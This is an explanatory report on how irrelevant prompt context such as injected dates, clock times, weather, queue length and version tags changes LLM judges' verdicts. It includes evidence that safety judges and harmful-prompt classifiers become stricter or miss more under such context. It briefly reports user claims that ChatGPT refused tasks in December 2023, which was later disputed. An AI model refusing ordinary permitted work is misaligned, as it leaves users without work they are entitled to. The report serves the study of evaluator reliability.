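# How irrelevant context such as time, weather and queue state affects the verdicts of LLM evaluators

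## What an LLM evaluator reads and what should not affect its verdict

An LLM evaluator, or LLM judge, is a large language model that reads a piece of work and returns a verdict, such as pass or fail, safe or unsafe, a score, or a choice between two answers. Organisations use these evaluators to grade answers, check whether software agents followed safety rules, and approve work before it reaches a customer. The prompt, which is all the text the model receives, contains the work and the grading criteria, and often details irrelevant to the grade, such as a timestamp, a version tag or the number of cases still waiting. Researchers have found that changing such details can change the verdict even when the work and the criteria stay the same.

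Published experiments cover dates, administrative tags and unrelated text, but none appears to have varied the weather or a stated queue length in an LLM evaluator's prompt. Any claim about those two details is therefore an inference from similar cases.

### Uses and inputs

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, describes automated grading, often by an LLM, as "increasingly central" to how organisations measure and compare AI systems. Verdicts are also used to train models. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, lists among their uses selecting synthetic training data and providing reward signals for reinforcement learning (training in which a model receives a number for each output and adjusts towards higher ones).

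Evaluators are common in working products too, usually alongside people. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 52% of the practitioners surveyed used LLM judges, 74% relied on human checks and 39% combined the two. Some of the teams interviewed send low-confidence cases to experts and only spot-check the rest, so the judge's output largely determines which cases a person sees.

Customer support is a typical setting for LLM evaluators. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the financial company Nubank uses LLM judges to score conversations handled by its AI agents. For an agent that answers questions about card delivery, the criteria include whether the agent checked the delivery data, kept its reply concise and resolved the case. Nubank used the scores to drop weak versions of the agent.

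A judge's prompt usually opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions. The rubric and the item to be judged follow. The rubric is the written criteria or policy that the verdict is supposed to follow. In *SkillForge* (2026), a system for cloud technical support, the judge receives a summary of the customer's ticket, the dialogue so far, the reply under judgment and a human expert's reply for comparison. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026), the judge receives instructions, policies, conversation turns and logs of the agent's tool calls. It returns several ratings, and a fixed rule uses them to decide whether the conversation passes. One condition is a score of at least 4 out of 5 for following the workflow, so a drop from 4 to 3 on that rating is enough to fail the whole conversation.

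The input also includes metadata, which is information about the item or the run. NAAIMES gives timestamps, token counts and model names as examples. Software adds much of it automatically. A chat template, the code that formats messages into a model's input, may insert the current date, and a provider may add more on its servers. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) showed that GPT-5.1 could state the day's date when the user's prompt did not contain it. Tool logs also contain metadata. Gupta and colleagues advise developers to trim the records that tools return to an agent, because raw records often carry dozens of internal fields and raise the risk of the model "latching onto irrelevant details". A judge that receives untrimmed logs reads the same fields.

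From here on, this report uses an invented example in which an online shop has an LLM evaluator check drafted replies to customers. Replies that pass go to the customer, and the rest go to a member of staff. A customer has returned a pair of shoes, the order record shows a refund of €60, and the draft promises €60. The rubric asks whether the refund amount is correct. The software that assembles the prompt has put a status line above the rubric: "Friday 16:52, rain, 312 replies waiting".

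### The invariance condition

The verdict v depends on four things:

v = J(rubric, item, context, noise)

J is the evaluator. Context is everything else in or around the prompt, including the status line, and noise is whatever varies between runs of exactly the same prompt. Existing definitions are close to this one. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats the output as a function of the samples under judgment and an "evaluation context". In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) study judges of agent safety and write the verdict as a function of a policy and a trajectory, which is the record of what the agent did. Treating context and noise as separate terms makes it possible to ask what each contributes to the verdict.

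A judge should "remain invariant to irrelevant context", as Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, put it. Since noise alone can produce two different verdicts, the exact requirement has to concern probabilities. Take any two contexts c and c′ that the rubric treats as irrelevant. For every possible verdict v,

P(v | rubric, item, c) = P(v | rubric, item, c′).

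One way to estimate these probabilities is to send the model each prompt many times and count how often it returns each verdict. Another is to read them from the model's output layer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the second method, having the judge answer with a single token, A or B, and recording the probability the model assigned to each.

We can also use probabilities to detect effects that we would miss in a single run. Suppose the status line lowers the chance of a pass from 0.97 to 0.90. Most runs still end in a pass, but the judge has violated the condition. On a borderline item, the same drop could take the chance of a pass from 0.53 to 0.46 and change the most likely verdict from pass to fail.

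A judge should also respond to changes that matter, since one that passes everything is perfectly invariant but useless. Weng and colleagues therefore also replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, which should affect verdicts. Between 32% and about 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, almost all of them from unsafe to safe. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) applies both requirements to the item being judged. The score should stay the same when the answer is paraphrased or its layout changes, and it should flip when the answer's meaning is inverted.

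### Relevance depends on the rubric

Whether the time in the status line, 16:52 on Friday, is relevant depends on the rubric. If the rubric requires a reply within 24 hours and the customer wrote at 15:10 on Thursday, the evaluator needs the time to see that the draft is 1 hour and 42 minutes late. If the rule is "is the refund amount correct", the time doesn't affect whether €60 is right. Similarly, rain is relevant if the shop's policy requires a warning about deliveries in bad weather, and the queue is relevant if the policy permits shorter replies when more than 200 are waiting.

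Some context should affect the verdict, so stripping every prompt down to the bare item would be a mistake. A good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person asking is pregnant or has high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave human and LLM evaluators facts of this kind about the person asking. With these facts, agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and their stated reasons focused more on content and less on style.

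Rubrics seldom list what an evaluator should ignore, but some come close. The judge prompt printed in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes a fairness rule to assess the agent "only on information it could actually see". Under this rule, if a delivery record changed an hour after the agent replied, the new entry should not affect the agent's grade, even though it concerns the same parcel.

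Dates are the hard case because the same date can be relevant to one sentence of a reply and irrelevant to another. Suppose the shop's reply also tells a Vietnamese customer which province to write on the return label. Vietnam merged many of its provinces in 2025, so the right answer depends on the date, and a judge that isn't given the date has to rely on its training data. The date is still irrelevant to the sentence about the €60. The condition can handle this if the rubric sorts contexts into groups. The verdict on the label may then differ between a date before the merger and one after it, but it should not differ between two dates after it, such as a Tuesday and a Friday in the same month.

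*ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on the Vietnamese reform, varies whether the same relevant date appears in the system prompt, the question, an earlier turn or a tool's result. The benchmark tests models that answer questions, but a judge checking such answers must also handle a date that can appear in any of these places, and it needs the date that applied when the reply was sent. If the shop audits last year's replies, a template that inserts today's date can lead the judge to a wrong verdict, even though the date is accurate.

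### Counting changed verdicts

Suppose the shop has the evaluator judge ten stored replies under two status lines, the Friday one and "Tuesday 10:05, sun, 4 replies waiting". It also sends the Friday prompts a second time, unchanged. The verdicts below are invented.

| Reply | Friday | Friday again | Tuesday | Friday to Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | same |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | flip |
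| 3 | pass | pass | pass | same |
| 4 | fail | fail | pass | flip |
| 5 | fail | fail | fail | same |
| 6 | pass | fail | fail | flip |
| 7 | pass | pass | pass | same |
| 8 | fail | fail | pass | flip |
| 9 | pass | pass | pass | same |
| 10 | fail | fail | fail | same |

The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict differs between two conditions. Here it is 40%. The net shift is the change in the overall rate of one verdict, after flips in opposite directions cancel. Six replies pass on Friday and six on Tuesday, so the net shift is zero, and a manager who watches only the pass rate would miss the flips. But replies 2, 4, 6 and 8 were sent to the customer in one run and held for a member of staff in the other.

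When a prompt changes, answers that flip from correct to incorrect can be largely offset in the overall score by answers that flip the other way. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only the date in the prompts of six models answering benchmark questions. Changing from one plausible date to another flipped a median of 6.6% of items between correct and incorrect, while accuracy moved by a median of 2.3 percentage points. For one model on a coding benchmark, 20.5% of items flipped and the score moved by 3.5 points.

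The two measures are easy to confuse. Marioriyad and colleagues define their "verdict shift rate" as the proportion of judgments that change when two labels are swapped, which is a flip rate. But the caption to their results on recency labels describes a net shift, a difference between two selection rates. If the caption is right, the share of individual judgments that changed is at least as large as the printed figures.

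Rerun noise is the flip rate when you run exactly the same prompt again. In the table, only reply 6 changes between the two Friday runs, so rerun noise is 10%. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, sent each prompt ten times to each of four real judges, with the model version fixed and the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, set to zero. The flip rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across the judges.

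The excess flip rate is the flip rate between two contexts minus rerun noise, here 40% minus 10%, or 30 percentage points. Without this subtraction, a judge that is merely inconsistent can appear to be influenced by context. Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, and GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts per type of rewording. It also changed 6.8% in identical reruns, so the pooled excess was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed fewer verdicts in total, but its rerun noise was only 0.7%, so its excess was larger, at 3.6%.

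The excess can miss an effect of context if the tester measures rerun noise in only one context. Suppose a given reply passes with probability p under the Friday line and q under the Tuesday line, with every run independent. Two Friday runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and a Friday run and a Tuesday run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If the tester averages rerun noise over both contexts, the excess is exactly (p − q)², which is zero only when the invariance condition holds. If the tester reruns only the Friday prompt, p = 0.6 and q = 0.9 give a flip rate between contexts of 42% and rerun noise of 48%. The excess is then −6 percentage points, even though the status line changes the chance of a pass by 30 points.

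The excess flip rate grows with the square of the change in pass probability, so small changes have little effect on it. A change of 0.1 adds only one percentage point of excess flips, but if the change is in the same direction on every item, the net shift in the pass rate is ten points. A tester therefore needs both measures, and far more than ten items for the statistics to mean much.

None of these numbers measures whether a verdict was right. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) acknowledges this about its own flip rate, which compares each judge's verdict with the same judge's verdict on the unaltered text. That measures stability, and a stable judge can still be wrong every time. Measuring accuracy requires labels from people. Gupta and colleagues had analysts label support conversations, and after automatic tuning of the judge's instructions, its verdicts matched the analysts' majority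 on 73% to 89% of held-out cases, depending on the criterion.

### Three places where context can enter

The most obvious way for irrelevant context such as the time, weather or queue state to reach an LLM evaluator is through a status line in its prompt. If the status line changes while the item being judged stays the same, any verdict changes beyond those seen when the same prompt is rerun are the evaluator's failure.

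Context can also enter through the prompt of the model being judged. If the shop's drafting model also sees "312 replies waiting", it may write a shorter reply, and the judge may be correct to give that reply a different verdict. In one experiment, Zahran and colleagues had a model answer the same instructions under two dates and asked GPT-5.4 to compare the answers without knowing which date each came from. Where the answers differed, the judge declared a winner in 61% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the answering model. It never declared a winner in twelve control comparisons between identical answers. Because the date changed only in the answering model's prompt, the result is evidence about the answering models. Malaviya and colleagues separate the two cases by using one setting in which only the evaluator receives the context and another in which both models do.

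The third route is the computing system that runs either model, which can change the output even when the prompt is identical. NAAIMES warns that outputs vary at temperature zero partly because providers process requests in batches. Ayyagari suspects a similar cause for the judges' inconsistent verdicts but has not isolated it. A queue of 312 replies can therefore affect the evaluator through both the words in the prompt and the load on the servers, whereas rain can affect it only through the words. Comparing the shop's logs from a busy Friday with those from a quiet Tuesday would mix the effects of all three routes with any differences between the two days' customers.

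## Dates and times written into the prompt

If the online shop deleted its status line, its evaluator's prompt might still contain a date, because software automatically adds one to many models' prompts. Researchers have measured how changing the date affects models' answers. But no published experiment appears to have changed the date or hour in an LLM evaluator's prompt while keeping the item the same, so we have to infer the effect on verdicts.

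### How today's date gets into the prompt

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system or user, and a chat template converts the list into the single string of text that the model reads. Hugging Face's *Template writing* explains that a template is written in Jinja, a language that allows Python-like code, and that it prints each role and message with markers between them. Because the template is a small program, it can also read the computer's clock.

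The prompt template for Meta's Llama 3.2 adds two lines above the developer's system message. The first gives the model's knowledge cutoff, December 2023, and the second begins "Today Date:". Meta confirmed in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Apply chat template function strange behaviour* that the second line uses the current date unless the developer overrides it. A developer who runs the same evaluation on Monday and Tuesday therefore sends two different prompts without editing anything.

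Zahran and colleagues examined the prompt templates of six open models and found that five insert the current date from the system clock. The sixth, Llama 3.1, inserts 26 July 2024 unless someone supplies another date. A judge built on it could check a reply from December 2026 with a date more than two years old in its prompt. Granite and Mistral, two of the other five, include the date in a default system message, so it disappears when developers write their own.

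Companies that host models can add the date to the prompt on their servers, where customers can't see or edit it. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave the correct date when asked through OpenAI's API. It gave the date again, in French, when Willison's system prompt said only to speak French. If a provider uses Coordinated Universal Time, the prompt may already contain the next day's date at 19:00 on a winter evening in New York.

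Stating a different date doesn't reliably override the hidden one. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer described telling four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. Three gave that date, but gpt-5-mini gave 12 February, with the explanation that it was following the system message over the developer's instruction.

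Evaluation software rarely controls or records the date in the prompt. Zahran and colleagues audited eleven widely used packages and leaderboards, and none fixes the date by default or stores it as a field in its results. The date in the prompt can't be safely inferred from the time of the run. In one leaderboard's saved prompts for Llama 3.2, the date was 26 July 2024, although the run took place on 27 September. Of 16 conference papers that ran models with templates that read the clock, none reported the date in the prompt, although 13 named the type of graphics processor.

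The audit also found a way for dates to reach LLM judges. AlpacaEval, a package that uses one model to compare other models' answers, includes a judge configuration that applies the judge model's own template. If that template adds a date to the prompt, the judge reads it along with the answers.

### Answers under different dates

To measure the effect, Zahran and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice exam questions, school mathematics, instructions with checkable constraints, and short Python programs. Each model answered 96 items per benchmark under a baseline date in June or July 2026 and under eight dates drawn at random from 2024 to 2026. The models always chose the most probable next token, and a second run with the baseline date reproduced every answer, so the date caused every flip.

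The 6.6% flip rate between two plausible dates, mentioned earlier, is the median across 24 combinations of model and benchmark. On a 96-item test, roughly six items change at that rate, but the score typically moves by only two because the changes partly cancel out, as with four new errors and two new successes.

They also moved the date by one day, which changed only one token of the prompt, and the median flip rate was still 4.3%. When they kept the date fixed and instead reduced the batch size (the number of prompts the hardware processes together) from 32 to 8, the median flip rate was 4.2%. The table gives each model's flip rate, averaged over the four benchmarks.

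| Model | Two dates in 2024–2026 | One day apart | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |

For four of the six models, changing the date by one day flipped about as many items as changing it by months or years. The two Llama models changed noticeably less from one day to the next. The date also looks less exceptional when compared with batch size. However, engineers can keep the batch size constant, while a template that inserts the current date changes the prompt every day.

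In one case, a model's answer changed with the date in the prompt, although the question had nothing to do with dates. Llama-3.2-3B had to find the zeros of x² + 1 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 counts as 0. With 10 February 2025 in the prompt, it calculated 1² + 1 = 2, treated the result as nonzero and answered that there were no zeros. With 12 February, it wrote the same sum as 0 and chose the right answer.

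Averages understate how much results can differ between two dates. Zahran and colleagues enlarged their set of dates with the six from 2024 to 2026 that most changed each model's output on a benchmark. Between the two most different dates in the enlarged set, a median of 12.0% of items flipped and accuracy differed by a median of 6.2 points. The largest gap was 24 points, for gpt-oss-20B on the instruction benchmark. At the worse of those two dates, 42 of the model's 96 attempts reached no final answer, compared with 28 at the baseline date. A search over dates in any year found some that lowered the Llama models' accuracy by up to 36.5 points, largely because the models refused to answer, but these were implausible dates such as 17 January 3846.

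Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open models with every date in 2024 and independently reached similar conclusions. A model's accuracy on its best and worst dates differed by an average of 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions, 7.8 on school mathematics and 4.8 on programming. Two ordinary dates would usually differ by less, but on one benchmark two models swapped first and second place between 26 and 27 June.

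No date consistently produced better scores. When the researchers compared two models on the same questions, a given date moved both scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. The date therefore acts as noise specific to each model and dataset, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed effect for each date.

They also tested a hosted model, GPT-5.1, over one week in December 2025. Its accuracy varied by up to 4% on a set of 198 difficult science questions, or about eight questions. They ran each test twice per date, got identical scores, and concluded that the date caused the variation. This evidence is weaker than the results from open models because the date changed only when the real day did. Any other change OpenAI made to its servers from one day to the next could also have caused the variation.

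Answers changed mostly on questions where the model was unsure. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% on questions where the answer stayed the same all year, and 42% where it changed. But for Gemma 3 4B the average was still 89% on the questions that changed, so high confidence doesn't guarantee a stable answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked one model for step-by-step reasoning, which made its answers less stable. The date altered the first few words of the reasoning, and later steps built on the difference.

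The two studies seem to disagree about whether the date matters more than batch size. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues rank the date higher, based on Llama 3.1 8B and one benchmark. The model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points across dates and 0.4 across batch sizes, a difference too small to support a ranking. In the same comparison, rewording the system prompt changed accuracy as much as changing the date did. Stating a different user location also did so in a preliminary test. The date may stand out only because it is the part of the prompt that changes most often without anyone noticing.

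### When a judge compares the answers

A change in an answer can affect a judge's verdict even when a right-or-wrong score stays the same. Zahran and colleagues found that the wording of the final answer differed between two dates in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. When GPT-5.4 compared answers that differed in this way, it named a winner in 61% to 73% of cases. The date appeared only in the answering model's prompt, not in the judge's.

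GPT-5.4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a winner counted only if it won both times, which removes verdicts that depend on which answer comes first. Where only one of the two answers passed the benchmark's automatic check, GPT-5.4 chose that answer in 75% to 100% of the verdicts with a winner, depending on the model, so the verdicts partly reflected real differences in quality. If a company compares two AI systems by generating one system's answers on Monday and the other's on Thursday, part of the difference in the judge's scores may come from the dates in the systems' prompts.

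GPT-5.4 may have received a date anyway. In another OpenAI forum thread, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reports that the model gets a hidden system prompt with the current date even through the API. Nobody varied that date in the experiment, so its effect on the verdicts is unknown.

### Stating the hour

Kelvin Law tested whether a stated clock time changes GPT-5.1's answers. The 20 short prompts covered arithmetic, letter counting and logic puzzles, and each had one correct answer. Law made 25 versions of each prompt, one with no time and one for each hour of the day, with a sentence such as "It is currently 2:00 PM". Each version ran 20 times at temperature zero, for 10,000 calls in total.

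Accuracy was 85.2% with no time in the prompt and between 73% and 77% when any hour was included, a drop that Law puts at about 10%. The choice of hour made no clear difference, and noise could explain any drop in accuracy from 9 a.m. to 3 a.m.

Most of the loss came from how Law scored the answers. Asked how many times the letter e appears in "nevertheless", the model answered "4" when the prompt gave no time. When the prompt included a time, the model gave the same number in a full sentence, which the scoring program marked wrong because it accepted only an exact match. Law's explanation is that a sentence about the time resembles the start of a conversation and draws a chattier reply.

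The same thing could happen to an evaluator. Suppose the shop's software expects the single word "pass" and treats anything else as a failure. If a status line leads the evaluator to write "The refund amount is correct, so this passes", the software holds a good reply for staff to review. The evaluator assessed the refund correctly, but the recorded verdict changed. A tester who reads only the recorded verdicts would mistake a formatting problem for a change in judgment.

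The test has two weaknesses. Repeated runs at temperature zero give much the same output, so the 10,000 calls provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent trials would. A drop from 85% to 75% is equivalent to two more of the 20 prompts going wrong. Law also compared prompts that stated an hour with prompts that had no added sentence. Without a placebo sentence of similar length and form but no usable meaning, the test can't separate the effect of the time from the effect of adding any sentence.

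Law changed only the words in the prompt. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) examines whether a hosted model's performance also varies with the actual time of day and day of the week.

### The "winter break" of December 2023

The idea that a date can change a model's behaviour first attracted wide attention in late 2023, when users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that some had noticed it refusing tasks after Thanksgiving. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it had not updated the model since 11 November, according to CIO Dive. Some users then suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December.

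Rob Lynch, a product manager, tested this idea and posted the results on 11 December (quoted in Willison, 2023). He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with two system prompts, one saying it was May and the other saying it was December. Across 477 completions for each month, the answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. A t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, gave a p-value below 0.0000003.

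Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, could not reproduce the result, even with a sample of 240, according to an update from Arawjo quoted in Science Times (2023). Arawjo also objected to the t-test because the lengths of the answers don't follow a normal distribution. With a test suited to such data, Arawjo found no significant difference, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*.

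The failed reproduction is a stronger argument than the objection to the t-test. With 477 completions per month, the averages should be close to normally distributed even if individual lengths aren't. Lynch's p-value implies a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. If Arawjo collected 240 completions for each month, a t-test would have had about a 95% chance of detecting a gap of that size. If 240 was the total, the chance would have been about 74%.

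Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley and chief technology officer of Databricks, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and might be due to chance. Lynch's p-value makes random sampling variation an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out other causes. If Lynch collected the May answers first, for example, a change in OpenAI's service between the two batches would have looked like an effect of the month.

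Later research gives the theory little support. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no common trend in accuracy from January to December. Zahran and colleagues found that the month affected the two Llama models, and that January dates shifted Llama-3.2-3B's output five times as much as its median date did. But they measured how much the output differed from the output under a July date, and a difference doesn't show that the model made less effort.

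### Evidence closer to the judge's own prompt

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, had 16 models sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases and changed one detail of a case at a time, including the date and time of the crime. Both are facts about the case being judged, and the study didn't vary the date or time of the sentencing itself. The researchers measured a flip rate, which is how often the sentence changed when a detail did, but they didn't subtract the changes that occur when the same prompt is rerun. They found widespread inconsistency across all 65 kinds of detail taken together, which doesn't isolate the effect of time.

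Zahran and colleagues provide a closer comparison with a different kind of evaluator. They trained small classifiers to flag harmful prompts from the internal activations of Llama-3.2-3B. The date was in the text that produced those activations, so changing it changed the classifiers' input. At the date used for training, the simpler type of classifier missed an average of 2.4% of harmful prompts. It missed 1.4% to 2.6% at the baseline date and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026, and 3.7% to 4.4% at the eight dates that most shifted the model's output, which fell in mid-December and mid-January. These averages cover only the deeper half of the model's layers, which the researchers selected after seeing where the largest changes occurred.

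A hosted model's scores have also changed with the knowledge cutoff it reported. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) collected the same ratings from chatbots every day. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those six days, its average score for the magnitude of proposed reforms was 3.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.67 on the January days. On the one day in that period when it again reported January, its comments returned to their usual length, and its ratings of how contested the reforms were also returned to their usual level. Anthropic may have changed the hidden prompt or switched to another version of the model, but daily observation can't distinguish between the two.

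Another experiment added audit timestamps to a judge's policy, so it tests the effect of including a timestamp rather than the effect of changing the date.

A change of date would still probably flip some verdicts. A judge that answers A or B chooses the letter in the same way as a model answering a multiple-choice question, and the date affected those answers in both benchmark studies. Judges that write out their reasoning first may be more affected, if the result for step-by-step answers also holds for judges. The size of the effect is much harder to predict. If the shop's evaluator had the 4.3% flip rate that Zahran and colleagues measured for a one-day change, about 13 of the 312 waiting replies would receive a different verdict the next day. But that rate comes from models answering test questions, and a judge with a clear rubric and few borderline items could have a much lower one.

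## Administrative notes, weather and other unrelated text

Software also adds to an evaluator's prompt text that has little or nothing to do with the date, such as a version number, an evaluator ID or, in the shop's case, the word "rain". The closest published test is a side experiment by Weng and colleagues, who added administrative notes to the safety policy that four judges applied. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, but much of that can be due to the variation that occurs when the same prompt is run again. Other researchers have found that unrelated text barely affects most judges' overall scores.

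### Version tags and audit timestamps

In the experiment, a judge read the record of what a software agent had done and called it safe or unsafe under a policy with six criteria, such as sharing user data without authorisation. Weng and colleagues then placed a short note before the policy and a log entry after it. In their example, the note gives the policy's version as 2.3 and a review date in late 2025, and the log entry holds an evaluator ID and a timestamp. Neither changes what the policy forbids. Each judge received 200 records. A strict and a lenient human label agreed on 150 of them, so the right verdict for those was fairly clear.

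| Judge | Flip rate | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | Rerun noise | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5% | 16 | 5 | 6.8% | 3.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9 | 1 | 5.0% | 0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 7 | 0 | 0.7% | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5% | 3 | 2 | 1.1% | 1.4 points |

After subtracting noise, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are similarly sensitive to the notes, although GPT-5.4-mini's raw flip rate is three times as high. Noise alone could explain all of DeepSeek's flips and about two thirds of GPT-5.4-mini's, but only a fifth of Haiku's.

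The excess figures are rough because the noise was measured on different sets of records. For GPT-5.4-mini, Weng and colleagues measured it on 500 records, 200 of them from a second benchmark, R-Judge. The model was less consistent on R-Judge, so its noise on the 200 records used here was probably below 6.8%, and its excess above 3.7 points. The samples are also small. If we treat the two measurements as independent, a 95% interval for the excess runs from about −1 to 8 points for GPT-5.4-mini and from about 0 to 5.5 for Haiku.

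The subtraction may also remove too much. Weng and colleagues measure noise by comparing pairs of single runs, but their reference verdict for each record is the majority of three runs, which varies less than a single run. Suppose a judge calls a record safe in 90% of runs. Two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with the majority of three others about 12% of the time. If the altered runs were compared with the majority, a judge that ignored the notes would get an excess of about −6 points on this record. On records where the judge is almost always consistent, the expected disagreement with the majority is about half the pairwise noise. The notes could therefore have a real effect of up to 2.5 points on DeepSeek, even though its measured excess is zero.

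The direction of the flips is better evidence that the notes mattered. Across the four judges, 35 of the 43 flips went from safe to unsafe. The share of unsafe verdicts rose by 5.5 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 4 for DeepSeek, 3.5 for Haiku and 0.5 for Gemini. For the first three, an imbalance this large would be unlikely if flips in both directions were equally probable. DeepSeek's flip rate equals its noise, but nine of its ten flips went from safe to unsafe. Plain reruns could also produce mostly safe-to-unsafe flips, though, if most of the borderline records usually received a safe verdict.

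Weng and colleagues suggest that version strings and review notes make a policy seem stricter. In the shop, an evaluator that reacted this way would hold more correct replies for staff to check.

Verdicts flipped on clear cases as well as doubtful ones. Of the 43 flips, 29 were on records where the strict and lenient human labels agreed, although three of the four judges flipped a larger share of the disputed records. A judge that passes this test may fail the rewording test described earlier, or vice versa. Gemini changed the fewest verdicts here but had the largest excess, 7.6%, under rewording. GPT-5.4-mini changed the most here, but rewording had no clear effect on it.

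Like Law's test of clock times, this test had no placebo text, so the extra length or the square brackets may explain the result more than the version number or the timestamp does. The word "reviewed" could also suggest that somebody had approved the policy, while nothing in the shop's status line suggests approval.

### Stable scores and changed verdicts

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They asked 13 judges, three of them built for safety screening, whether users' requests were safe. Many requests contained slang or references to recent events or local matters, and human annotators had written short explanations of these. In one condition, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each request was paired with one written for a different request.

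The shuffled explanations barely changed most judges' F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged requests that are really unsafe with the share of unsafe requests that the judge flags. The correct explanations did raise the F1 score, by an average of 0.06 on a set of 194 English requests that referred to things from after July 2024, so the judges hadn't ignored everything added to the prompt.

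However, flips in opposite directions can cancel out in an F1 score, as they can in a pass rate. The set of 194 requests contains 61 unsafe ones. Suppose a judge correctly flags 40 of them, misses 21 and wrongly flags 20 safe requests. With TP, FP and FN as the numbers of correct flags, false alarms and misses,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 80 / (80 + 20 + 21) ≈ 0.66.

Suppose that, after reading an irrelevant explanation, the judge catches 8 unsafe requests it had missed and misses 8 it had caught. It also corrects 8 false alarms and raises 8 new ones. The F1 score is still 0.66, but 32 of the 194 verdicts, or 16%, have flipped.

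Alloula and colleagues also counted individual flips. On a second set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of requests when the researchers added an explanation, whether relevant or irrelevant. Flips were about twice as common on average on the English set. Some of these verdicts would have flipped on a rerun anyway, so we can't tell from the counts how many flips the irrelevant text caused. But it could have caused many more than one would expect from the stable F1 scores.

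The judges that changed the most verdicts after a relevant explanation also tended to change the most after an irrelevant one. Nemotron Safety Guard, one of the specialised judges, was the most sensitive in all four experiments. A judge chosen because it makes good use of background information may therefore also be more influenced by irrelevant text.

GPT-4o also disregarded an irrelevant detail in a legal experiment. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave it a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case and varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared, which had no legal bearing on the outcome. The model followed precedent regardless of sympathy, whereas US federal judges who had decided the same case were swayed by it. The experiment used a single case and compared overall rates of decision. The study of Chinese criminal sentencing described earlier counted changes in individual sentences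 and found widespread inconsistency, so the choice of measure may explain part of the difference.

### From mathematics problems to judges

Research on distraction started with models that solve problems. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems and found that models made more mistakes. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) then included distraction in CALM, a benchmark of twelve biases in LLM judges. In its distraction test, a judge compares two answers after reading an irrelevant detail about one of the assistants that wrote them, such as its love of pasta.

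CALM measured how often the verdict stayed the same, but it didn't subtract rerun noise. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeated nine of CALM's twelve tests with that correction in October 2026. Its distraction test used 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and attached the irrelevant sentence to each answer in turn.

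Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Most are LLMs fine-tuned for this purpose. The researchers counted a model as biased in a test only if the 95% interval for its excess flip rate lay entirely above 5 points. By that standard, the irrelevant sentence biased none of the eight decision models, while rewriting an answer in an emotional tone biased all of them.

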